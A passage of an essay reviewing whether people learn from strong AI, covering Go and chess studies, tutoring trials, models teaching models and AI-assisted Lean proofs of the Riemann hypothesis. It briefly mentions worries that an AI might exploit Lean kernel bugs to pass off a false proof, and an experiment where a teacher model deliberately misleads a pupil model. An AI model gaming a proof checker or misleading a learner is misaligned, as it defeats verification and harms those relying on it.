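All this could happen if players had merely memorised the programs' moves, and Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

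- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice. Those moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players improved at answering an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, as if they had been played before 2016. Moves copied from such games would then no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

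These tests are convincing evidence that the professionals hadn't just memorised whole games, but weaker evidence that they hadn't memorised parts of them. Go players learn sequences for a single corner, and can use one correctly even when the whole-board position is new. A memorised second-best move would also pass the first test. So the professionals learned something that carries over to new positions, but it could be a stock of better local patterns or a better understanding of why they work.

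### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

The timing of two Go programs happens to help show what players learned from. AlphaGo's moves became public in March 2016, but few people could consult the program. Leela Zero, an open-source program that anyone could run, followed in October 2017. It shows the estimated chance of winning after each candidate move and how play might continue. Players can also try a different move and see the program's reply.

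Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals across three periods: before AlphaGo's victory, the 19 months after it, and the time after players could run a Go program themselves. On average, a professional's move left a chance of winning 3.5 percentage points lower than the program's choice would have. This gap barely changed in the second period and fell clearly in the third. Professionals who were doing military service at the time and had no access to the programs did not improve.

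Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions alone. But Leela Zero also gave players far more examples, let them choose positions from their own games, and immediately evaluated any move they wondered about. The benefit may have come as much from practice with feedback as from insight into the program's thinking. The comparison with soldiers makes it less likely that everyone was simply improving over time, though soldiers presumably also had less time to practise. Players saw only numbers and moves and had to work out the reasons for themselves, and the data don't show whether those reasons match the program's.

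The improvement was also confined to roughly the first 50 moves of games that last a little over 200. Between moves 51 and 140, where the loss per move was greatest, the curves from before and after overlap. Groups of stones have little contact in the opening, so a general idea about where to play can be enough. In the middle of the game, stones interact so much that players have to work through particular sequences. We would expect this pattern if people can learn a machine's concepts but can't match how much it calculates.

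In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other. They had KataGo predict who would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. Their measure, which they call tension, is high when a single move can affect many areas. In professional games, tension was steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level.

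The paper's title claims more than the data can support. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, when programs had started to improve but were not yet superhuman, and there is no comparison group without access to AI. Tension also doesn't measure skill. Cerioli and colleagues find that in balanced games people's error rates rise steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while strong programs still rarely make errors. Still, if professionals now choose more complex positions and lose no more per move than they used to, they may have improved at the middle game in a way the 2020 comparison could not detect.

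People may also pass these ideas on to each other. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that since 2017, professional Go players' moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often. It suggests that people copy a machine's solutions and then maintain them as they would any other tradition. A player could then learn an AI's idea from a colleague who had put it into human terms and perhaps changed it in doing so.

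### Engines that play like people

A superhuman program can show a beginner the best move, but it is an unusual training partner. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) examined the spread of early chess computers and found that players improved by training with them, mainly where human opponents were scarce. But the computers did not make typical human mistakes, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes.

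Some newer engines are designed to imitate human play, including its mistakes. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes two of them, Maia and Allie, which are trained to predict the move a person of a given rating would play instead of the strongest move. *Matilda* (2026) takes a related approach to Go, combining a strong engine's search with a model of how players of a given rank move.

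An engine that predicts the moves of players at different ratings can serve as a learner model. Suppose it predicts that most players rated 1500 will take a poisoned pawn, while most players rated 1700 will leave it alone. That position makes a good exercise for a 1500 player, who will probably make the mistake but is close to the level at which most players avoid it. A superhuman engine can identify the mistake but can't predict which players will make it.

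The models may capture more than surface habits. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that Maia-3, the latest of the series, relies on later layers of its network when researchers set it to imitate stronger players. The paper relates this to evidence that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But the resemblance is only suggestive, since using later layers of a network is not the same as planning further ahead.

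A strong engine can also adapt to a weaker partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) studied versions of chess in which a strong engine and a weak one share a side. In one version, a coin toss before each turn decides which of them moves. The strong engine's best move may then be bad for the team if the weak partner won't know how to follow it up. Engines trained to account for their partner did better in these games than a conventional engine that was stronger at ordinary chess.

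This applies to teaching as well. A line that wins by force after twelve exact moves is a poor recommendation for someone who will go wrong at the third. In these partnership games, though, the goal is for the team to win, so an engine can succeed by avoiding positions that expose its partner's weaknesses, while a teacher would sometimes have to choose them. The partners were also programs, so the results don't show whether a person would learn anything from such an engine.

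### Engines that explain themselves in words

For most players, the natural teacher is someone who explains why a move is good. Until recently, no program could both play very well and explain moves in words. Bhaskar and colleagues tried to do both with QUEEN, which joins a small language model to Leela, a chess network that is nearly superhuman even without looking ahead.

The researchers first taught QUEEN, a language model, to read Leela's internal activity by asking it questions with known answers, such as which pieces can give check or where a bishop will stand after a series of moves. Then they improved its explanations in a loop. QUEEN suggested three moves in a position and explained the position that followed each one. A second language model merged the three accounts into an explanation of the original position, including why two of the moves were worse. The researchers discarded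 the merged text if its line of play was illegal or worse than QUEEN's original line at the point where the two first differed, and trained QUEEN on the rest. After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess.

They compared QUEEN with leading general-purpose models and with C1-4B, an earlier chess model of similar size. In the table, a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with the best move according to Stockfish, a superhuman engine. The puzzle columns give results on 1,000 tactical puzzles. The last column shows how well the text uses chess concepts and avoids false statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

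| Model | Estimated rating | First move not a mistake | Whole line free of mistakes | Use of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |
| C1-4B | lost all 32 games | 43.2% | not tested | 2.16 |

QUEEN plays best by a wide margin, but three of the weaker players score higher for their use of concepts. The training loop helps to explain this, because its filter compares moves with Stockfish's evaluations but does not check the reasons given for them. The moves therefore improve from round to round, but if QUEEN wrongly calls something a fork, the mistake can survive the merging and return as training data. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The concept scores come from GPT-5.6-Sol, which rated its own explanations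 highest, so the exact differences deserve some caution.

Other tools can check part of the wording. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) sorts the false statements in language models' chess commentary into types that a program can detect, such as naming an illegal move or putting a piece on the wrong square. A subtler type is a false claim about what a move changed, such as praising it for defending a pawn that already had a defender. A filter of this kind could remove many errors from QUEEN's training texts, but it would have more trouble catching true statements that are irrelevant to the choice of move.

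An explanation also has to give more space to the moves that matter most. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a similar combination of language model and chess engine that comments on whole games. The system gives a full paragraph to moves that abruptly change the engine's picture of the position, for example by making a king unsafe, and a single clause to routine moves. Human annotators do much the same, but the moves that most change the engine's picture are not necessarily the ones a particular reader finds hard.

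Even a sound explanation from QUEEN might not convey what Leela knows. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's move and invent a reason afterwards. But it also means that a pupil is learning the judgement of QUEEN, the weaker player. The explanation also may not reflect QUEEN's own grounds for its move. Researchers could test this by altering the explanation, which QUEEN writes before it formally states its best move, and seeing whether the move changes, as Lanham and colleagues did with written reasoning.

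The evaluation of QUEEN did not include human learners. The three phases of the grandmaster study would suit an experiment that did. Some players could study AlphaZero's or Leela's lines without an explanation, others could study the same lines with one, and both groups could then solve new positions unaided. A third group could study unrelated positions, which would provide the control that the grandmaster study lacked. Club players would be easier to recruit than world champions.

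## Whether stronger models teach better or worse

None of the chess and Go studies compared a stronger teacher with a weaker one while keeping the pupils and the material the same. They therefore don't show whether teaching gets worse as the gap in ability between an AI and its pupils grows.

Suppose a pupil asks what happens to a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. A very strong teacher may just reply "multiply by 0.96", because getting from the percentages to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 no longer feels like a step. A weaker teacher who has to work it out will write that €100 becomes €120, that a fifth of €120 is €24, and that €96 is left, which the pupil can follow. Psychologists call the strong teacher's problem the curse of knowledge, because people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it.

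But suppose the pupil has already answered that the price ends up where it started. A strong teacher may see at once that she took both percentages of the same amount, and ask her what 20% of €120 is. On this view, greater ability helps a teacher model the learner and find simpler explanations. Both effects could occur in the same AI, and which is stronger might depend on the pupil or subject.

### Knowing what people find hard

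A teacher who skips steps presumably misjudges which steps are hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this misjudgement in 21 language models. The researchers used about 4,200 questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Test-takers had already answered these questions, so the researchers knew how hard people found them. Each model saw a question with its correct answer and estimated the difficulty.

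The researchers then compared each model's ordering of the questions, from easiest to hardest, with the ordering from the human results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.28. The models tended to rate questions as too easy, and their ratings were closer to each other than to the human results.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better at this, and at the top of the range GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). But the larger model did better in all five comparisons their figures allow between a smaller and a larger model of the same series.

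| Series | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o (mini and full) | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 (mini and full) | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The researchers blame the curse of knowledge for the poor results. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models, so most of those questions were easy for the models. When the researchers told models to answer as a weak student would, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. A model that can't imitate a weak student's mistakes may also have trouble anticipating them when it teaches.

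But this explanation fits some of the data badly. GPT-5 had the best correlation on the medical questions (0.36), although it answered about 95% of them correctly. On SAT maths its correlation was only 0.25, while GPT-4o reached 0.55 despite solving nearly as many of the questions. Something besides ability must account for that difference. GPT-5's overall correlation also rose from 0.34 to 0.47 when the researchers averaged its estimates across several student roles. They attribute this to averaging out noise, since the models were not convincing in any single role.

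Results from the Teaching Monster Challenge, a 2026 competition, also suggest that models handle content well but are far weaker at adapting it to the learner (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*). AI systems had to produce a complete lesson video from a topic and a description of the learner. Some tasks came in pairs with the same topic but different learners. Judges rated the videos, but nobody tested whether viewers learned anything.

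A tutor in conversation has an easier task than either of these because it can see the pupil's mistakes instead of having to predict them.

### An hour of tutoring from 13 different AI tutors

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) had AI tutors prepare 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, for the GRE, an exam that many US graduate schools use for admissions. Most participants did either the maths part or the verbal part, and 86 did both in separate sessions.

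Participants first answered 27 questions unaided and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or, in the control group, watching videos unrelated to the exam. Finally, they answered 27 new questions unaided. Experts had matched each new question to an earlier one in topic, format and difficulty. About half the participants took the two tests in the opposite order, so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning.

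Each part of the exam had 13 AI tutors, 12 of which taught both parts. Each AI tutor received the participant's first test, planned a lesson, wrote practice problems and taught by typed chat. The human tutors, who had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for at least five years, had the same information and taught by video call. No tutor saw the second test.

Participants without tutoring improved by 7.8 percentage points, presumably because they reviewed their mistakes and got used to the test. AI tutoring added 6.15 points to that (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or one to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutoring added 7.04 points.

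Northcutt and colleagues found that participants with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.18 less to 1.03 more. They describe AI and human tutoring as statistically equivalent because the whole interval falls within the margin they treated as unimportant, a difference of up to 4.09 points.

The equivalence margin of 4.09 points is generous, since it is more than half of what human tutoring added. The interval lies well inside the margin, but its width is uncertain because it depends on only 140 human-taught sessions, 102 of them in a single cluster connected by shared tutors or repeat participants. Excluding everyone who took part twice reduces this problem and still gives equivalence. The result was not equivalent on the verbal part alone, where participants with human tutors gained about 2.2 points more.

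The table gives gains for some of the tutors, adjusted for the participants' starting scores.

| Tutor | Average gain (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting tested | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 11.8 to 16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
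| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

Gemma 4 31B, a small model, cost less than seven cents per session, compared with $21.24 for GPT-5.5 Pro and an assumed $75 for a person. It was one of six AI tutors that individually passed the test of equivalence with human tutors. It passed narrowly, with an interval for the difference that ran from 3.93 points below human tutors to 1.75 points above. At the lower end of that range, Gemma would have delivered less than half the benefit of a human tutor. The researchers ran 12 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, which makes a pass by chance more likely.

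More expensive models did not reliably teach more. Across the 12 tutors that taught both parts, the rank correlation between cost and learning gain was 0.378. With so few tutors, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time (calculated here, not in the paper). A joint test detected no differences in learning gain among the 12 (p = 0.755). Newer models had no obvious advantage either. Opus 5 ranked below Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked below Gemini 3.5 Flash, though these differences could be due to chance.

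The 12 tutors may still differ in quality. The best and worst differ by 3.9 points, or about one question in 27, and a comparison between two tutors could easily miss a true difference of two or three points. That difference would matter to students, since AI tutoring as a whole added only about six points.

Expert tutors who judged the lesson plans, however, clearly preferred Anthropic's models, particularly the Opus series. Opus 5 also came first on a count of six habits that research on teaching recommends, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Yet the participants it taught had only the tenth-highest gain of the 12 groups. A lesson can evidently look better to experts without producing a measurable benefit, at least in a single hour.

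Northcutt and colleagues suggest that fast replies may make up for weaker teaching. In the maths sessions, a reply time ten seconds shorter went with 5.19 more messages, ten more messages with 0.52 more correct practice problems, and ten more correct problems with 5.62 more points of improvement. Multiplying these gives only about 0.15 points for replies ten seconds faster, even if every link is causal. More motivated or able students may also write more and solve more. None of the three links was statistically significant in the verbal sessions.

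A more likely reason is that nearly all these models already knew the material well enough, so extra ability made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini may have been an exception, because students disputed its answers to about 11% of the maths practice problems they attempted, though the students were probably wrong in some of those disputes.

The size of the gap also varies with the student. When people were split into four groups by their starting maths score, AI tutoring clearly helped the two lowest groups, but its benefit for the highest group was uncertain. The weakest students also had the most room to improve, so their gains may not mean that a wide gap is good for learning.

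*StudentBench* has other limits. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted. No group spent the hour working through practice problems alone, so some or all of the benefit could have come from the practice rather than the teaching. The researchers excluded 186 AI sessions because the participant hardly took part, though restoring nearly all of them made little difference. Handshake AI funded the work, and the participants came from Handshake's platform. The researchers have released their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

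### Same model, different rules

Other experiments kept the model the same and changed what it would do for the student. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 in high-school maths classes in Turkey. Open access to the chatbot raised students' scores during practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. The experiment on fractions, where people could get a solution by typing "answer?", showed the same pattern. A second version of the GPT-4 tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solutions, largely avoided the harm.

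Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that students with the guarded version scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the later test than those with open access. Both groups used GPT-4, so the gap in ability between the model and the students can't explain the difference in scores.

Contractor and Reyes also looked for other experiments that steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool, and found six, including the Turkish one. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves scored higher afterwards, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference to test scores.

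Their own trial is the supervised study of 211 students whose gains depended on whether they had asked for explanations. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had studied without GPT-4o averaged 56.3%, and those who could use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the GPT-4o group was still 3.9 points ahead, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

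Part of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because students with AI access broke the rules more often during the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted to cheating reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller effect measured then is more trustworthy.

The students' essays show that work done with AI can be a misleading measure of learning. About 9% of those who used the AI had it do the work for them. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, so anyone who graded only those essays would have concluded that these students had learned the most. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the same students scored 0.14 standard deviations below the control group. The exact figures are unreliable because there were very few of these students and they had chosen to work this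 way.

Students were also poor judges of how much they had learned. AI access raised test scores without changing how much students thought they knew about the topic. Those who had studied without it guessed that AI would have raised their score on a test a week later by 25.5 points.

### A classroom trial with a test on the next topic

Most of these tests covered the same material as the lesson. The 2025 report *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial that also included a question from the next topic. In the trial, Google and the online maths-learning platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools.

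The pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then retried the question. Some pupils always received a written hint. For the others, the platform chose at random each time between a chat with a human tutor and a chat with LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
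|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt at the same question correct | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later question in the unit correct | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit correct | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second attempt came straight after a conversation about that question, so a correct answer is weak evidence of learning. The question from the next unit is more informative because it is close to a transfer test, although each unit builds on the one before. Pupils taught by LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get it right than those taught by a human tutor. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points less likely to 12.4 points more likely, and the researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%.

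Any advantage is due to the model and its supervisor together. A human tutor read each message before the pupil did, approved 76.4% of them with at most tiny changes, and edited or rewrote the rest. The 3,617 drafts contained only five factual errors. The most common reason for editing was pace, at 44.3% of the changes. LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or run out of patience. This looks like a failure to model the learner, and the supervisors made up for it.

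Some tutors told the researchers that they had also learned new ways of asking questions or explaining a topic from LearnLM. At least some tutors seem to have taught both with LearnLM and alone. If they used LearnLM's methods when teaching alone, the trial would understate the difference between the two kinds of session.

### Models that teach other models

Experiments with human pupils have used only a narrow range of teachers. When the pupil is also a language model, researchers can vary the capability of both teacher and pupil. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten pupils, with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, to imitate written solutions to 7,500 competition maths problems. They then measured each pupil's average score on five maths tests.

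One comparison used solutions from a model with 72 billion parameters and a model with 3 billion. The other used solutions from two models of the same size. One wrote long solutions, often reconsidering its steps, and the other wrote short, direct ones. The table shows the differences for the six pupils from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Pupil's size (billions of parameters) | Large teacher minus small teacher | Long solutions minus short solutions |
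|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| 7 | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| 14 | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| 32 | +6.5 | +13.7 |

Which teacher worked better depended on the pupil. The evidence against large teachers is weak, because only three of the ten pupils did worse with one, and one of those differences is tiny. One more correct answer on the hardest test, which has 30 questions, raises the average by 0.67 points. The result for long solutions is more consistent. All five pupils with 3 billion parameters or fewer, including two from the Llama family, did worse with them, and all five larger pupils did better.

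Li and colleagues found that training most changed how likely the pupils were to use words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". The small pupils may therefore have picked up the style of careful reasoning without the ability to do it. Missing knowledge also seems to have contributed, since a small pupil specialised in maths had less trouble with the long solutions than a general one of the same size.

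Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter pupil scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions only and 40.3 for long ones only. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers helped by a similar amount. Human pupils might also benefit from seeing an expert's occasional full working among many simpler examples, but this experiment can't establish that.

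These teachers solved problems in their usual way, without adapting to the pupils, and the pupils copied the solutions. The experiment therefore tests the prediction about skipped or unsuitable steps, but it doesn't show how well a strong teacher could teach if it used its understanding of the pupil.

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the teacher. It read a small model's failed attempts at maths problems and listed the missing skills. The researchers then chose training examples that needed those skills. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 44.0% to 51.5% on a standard maths test, while ordinary training on the same collection of problems brought it only to 44.8%. Many of the missing skills were basic, such as simple algebra, even though the model had already been trained extensively on such problems.

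This supports the idea that a capable teacher can find out what a pupil lacks and use it to choose better examples, as machine teaching theory predicts. The main comparison was between methods of choosing examples, so it does not show that an even stronger teacher would do this better.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers directly, in conversation with the same pupil, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Each teacher received a list of topics from the syllabus of the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, but not the exam questions. It taught the topics one by one, for at most 30 turns in total, and then the pupil answered the exam questions.

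| Teacher | Pupil's score on Gaokao maths | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.53% | – |
| None, but the pupil sees the list of topics | 64.90% | 4.37 |
| Another copy of the pupil | 66.54% | 6.01 |
| GPT-5 | 67.63% | 7.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.13% | 7.60 |
| Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters | 68.16% | 7.63 |

The pupil gained only 1.62 points more from the best teacher than from a copy of itself. A copy has no knowledge that the pupil lacks, so most of the improvement must come from the pupil going over what it already knew. The pupil's scores with 64 tries per question fit this explanation. Before any teaching, it answered 97.59% of the questions correctly at least once, and teaching barely changed that figure.

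After lessons from GPT-5, the pupil's score fell by 5.69 points in chemistry and 3.08 in physics, but rose by 4.88 in history. Giving the pupil only the list of topics also lowered its chemistry and physics scores, by slightly more than five points each, so the lessons may not have caused the drops. The researchers suggest that physics and chemistry questions require a pupil to apply ideas to complicated situations, which is harder to teach from a list of topics.

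The teachers also did worse when given worked examples. With GPT-5 as the teacher, the pupil's gain in maths fell from 7.10 points to 4.06, less than it gained from the list alone. The teachers spent the lesson correcting the pupil's mistakes on those particular problems and neglected the general ideas. Stronger solvers may be especially prone to this, but all three teachers tested this way did it.

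The comparison with human learning is loose. The lesson did not change the pupil model's weights, and the whole conversation remained in its context while it answered, much as if a person took an exam with the lesson notes on the desk.

In an early study, *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha and colleagues (2023) had one language model explain problems to a weaker one. The explanations helped the pupil, and they helped more when the teacher used a model of that pupil to decide what to write. The pupil also improved on later problems that came without explanations. But when the researchers had the teacher deliberately mislead the pupil, the pupil's performance could fall to the level of random guessing.

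### Lessons that people could already teach

These lessons covered GRE maths, the common mistakes of 14-year-olds and the Gaokao syllabus, which all belong to M∩H, the knowledge that humans and machines share. The AI tutors had no concepts to convey that a good human teacher would lack, so the experiments measure a gap in skill.

Even the gap in skill probably varied less than the list of models suggests. The average participant in *StudentBench* began by getting about half of the maths questions wrong, while Gemma and GPT-5.5 Pro could both solve nearly everything on the exam, although the two models differ greatly on harder problems. The comparison of long and short solutions comes closer to testing a gap in the amount of reasoning, and the weakest pupils did worse with the long ones. But those pupils were small language models, and people can reread a long solution, skip parts of it or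 ask about a line they don't understand.

None of the trials checked whether the lessons were faithful. An AI tutor could raise GRE scores by teaching a rule of thumb that it would not use itself.

Familiar material is also easier for a model to teach because people have already explained it. A model's training text includes many explanations of percentages, written by people who knew which mistakes beginners make. Even a small model can draw on these without working out why a pupil is confused. No such explanations existed for 9.Bg5, AlphaZero's bishop move in the grandmaster study. To explain the move, a language model would have to work out what a grandmaster fails to see in it, and models are not yet good at judging what people find hard even in ordinary exam questions.

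## Mathematics: from a checked proof to an understood one

When a chess program picks 9.Bg5 as the best move, a player has to trust it or find the reasons alone. A mathematical proof contains its reasons, and a computer can check every step. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and computer checks left little doubt that they were true. But mathematicians often couldn't say why, because nobody had yet turned the proofs into something a person could follow.

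### What a computer check establishes

Many of these proofs are written in the programming language Lean. Its core, a small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions, or results it has already accepted. Ordinary papers leave out steps that an expert could fill in, but a Lean proof has to contain them all. Most people writing proofs in Lean build on its shared mathematics library, Mathlib.

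The most demanding case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes up to any number x. Up to one million, it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 in this example. The hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and according to the hypothesis all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

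On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain them.

Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that by the same evening every file had compiled and two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds:

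- Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had carefully vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the files was exactly Mathlib's statement. Without this step, someone could have altered a definition so that the theorem became trivially true.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

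The last point matters more than it used to because, as Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including a few in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, though Breitner has not seen one try without being asked. He wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

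The result is about as certain as mathematics can make it, but the check only covers whether the theorem follows. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations. A checker treats a routine fact about inequalities the same way as the idea that makes the proof work. Neal McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

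### Reading the Riemann proof

A version in ordinary mathematical language existed, but Alpöge thought it unfit to publish. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long. Frank Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages. Someone studying ten pages a day would still need more than 16 years to finish it.

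Much of that length was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. A shorter proof is not always easier to follow, and the edition meant for readers has about 300,000 lines. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

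Other people tried to explain the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the hypothesis. In rough outline, the easier part starts from the fact that the relevant zeros come in pairs, mirrored about the line where the real part is 1/2, so it is enough to show that none lie to the right of the line. Each zero adds a wave to a certain sum over the primes, and the further right the zero, the faster its wave grows. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like x^0.6. At x = 10²⁰ that is 10¹², apart from a constant factor, compared with 10¹⁰ for √x.

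The hard estimate is an upper limit on sums of this kind. The limit grows only slightly faster than √x, and it holds throughout certain stretches of numbers from Y to Y^1.5, with Y as large as one likes. A wave that grew like x^0.6 would eventually exceed the limit in one of these stretches, so no such zero can exist. The same reasoning rules out zeros with any real part above 1/2.

A reader can follow this outline without understanding why the hard estimate is true. According to the atlas, the estimate relies on chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and on several other advanced parts of number theory. Rubinstein's guide stops at about the same point. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, and its 265-page second version appeared two days after the announcement. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality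 and two further estimates, then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, although the Lean files prove everything the theorem needs.

McBurnett lists further attempts, including Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps taken on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Mathematicians have made rapid progress in two weeks and now know the argument's overall structure, but the part that was new in November is still the least understood.

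### Why some results were easier to learn

On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked the result and two other new ones by how "digested" they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians digest a correct proof by turning it into understanding that they can explain and reuse. The three results are useful to compare because Alpöge worked on all of them, all relied heavily on AI, and all had Lean proofs.

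The proof put into the most understandable form was by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, who wrote a paper that people could read. It shows that under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction, a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time with no outside force acting on it.

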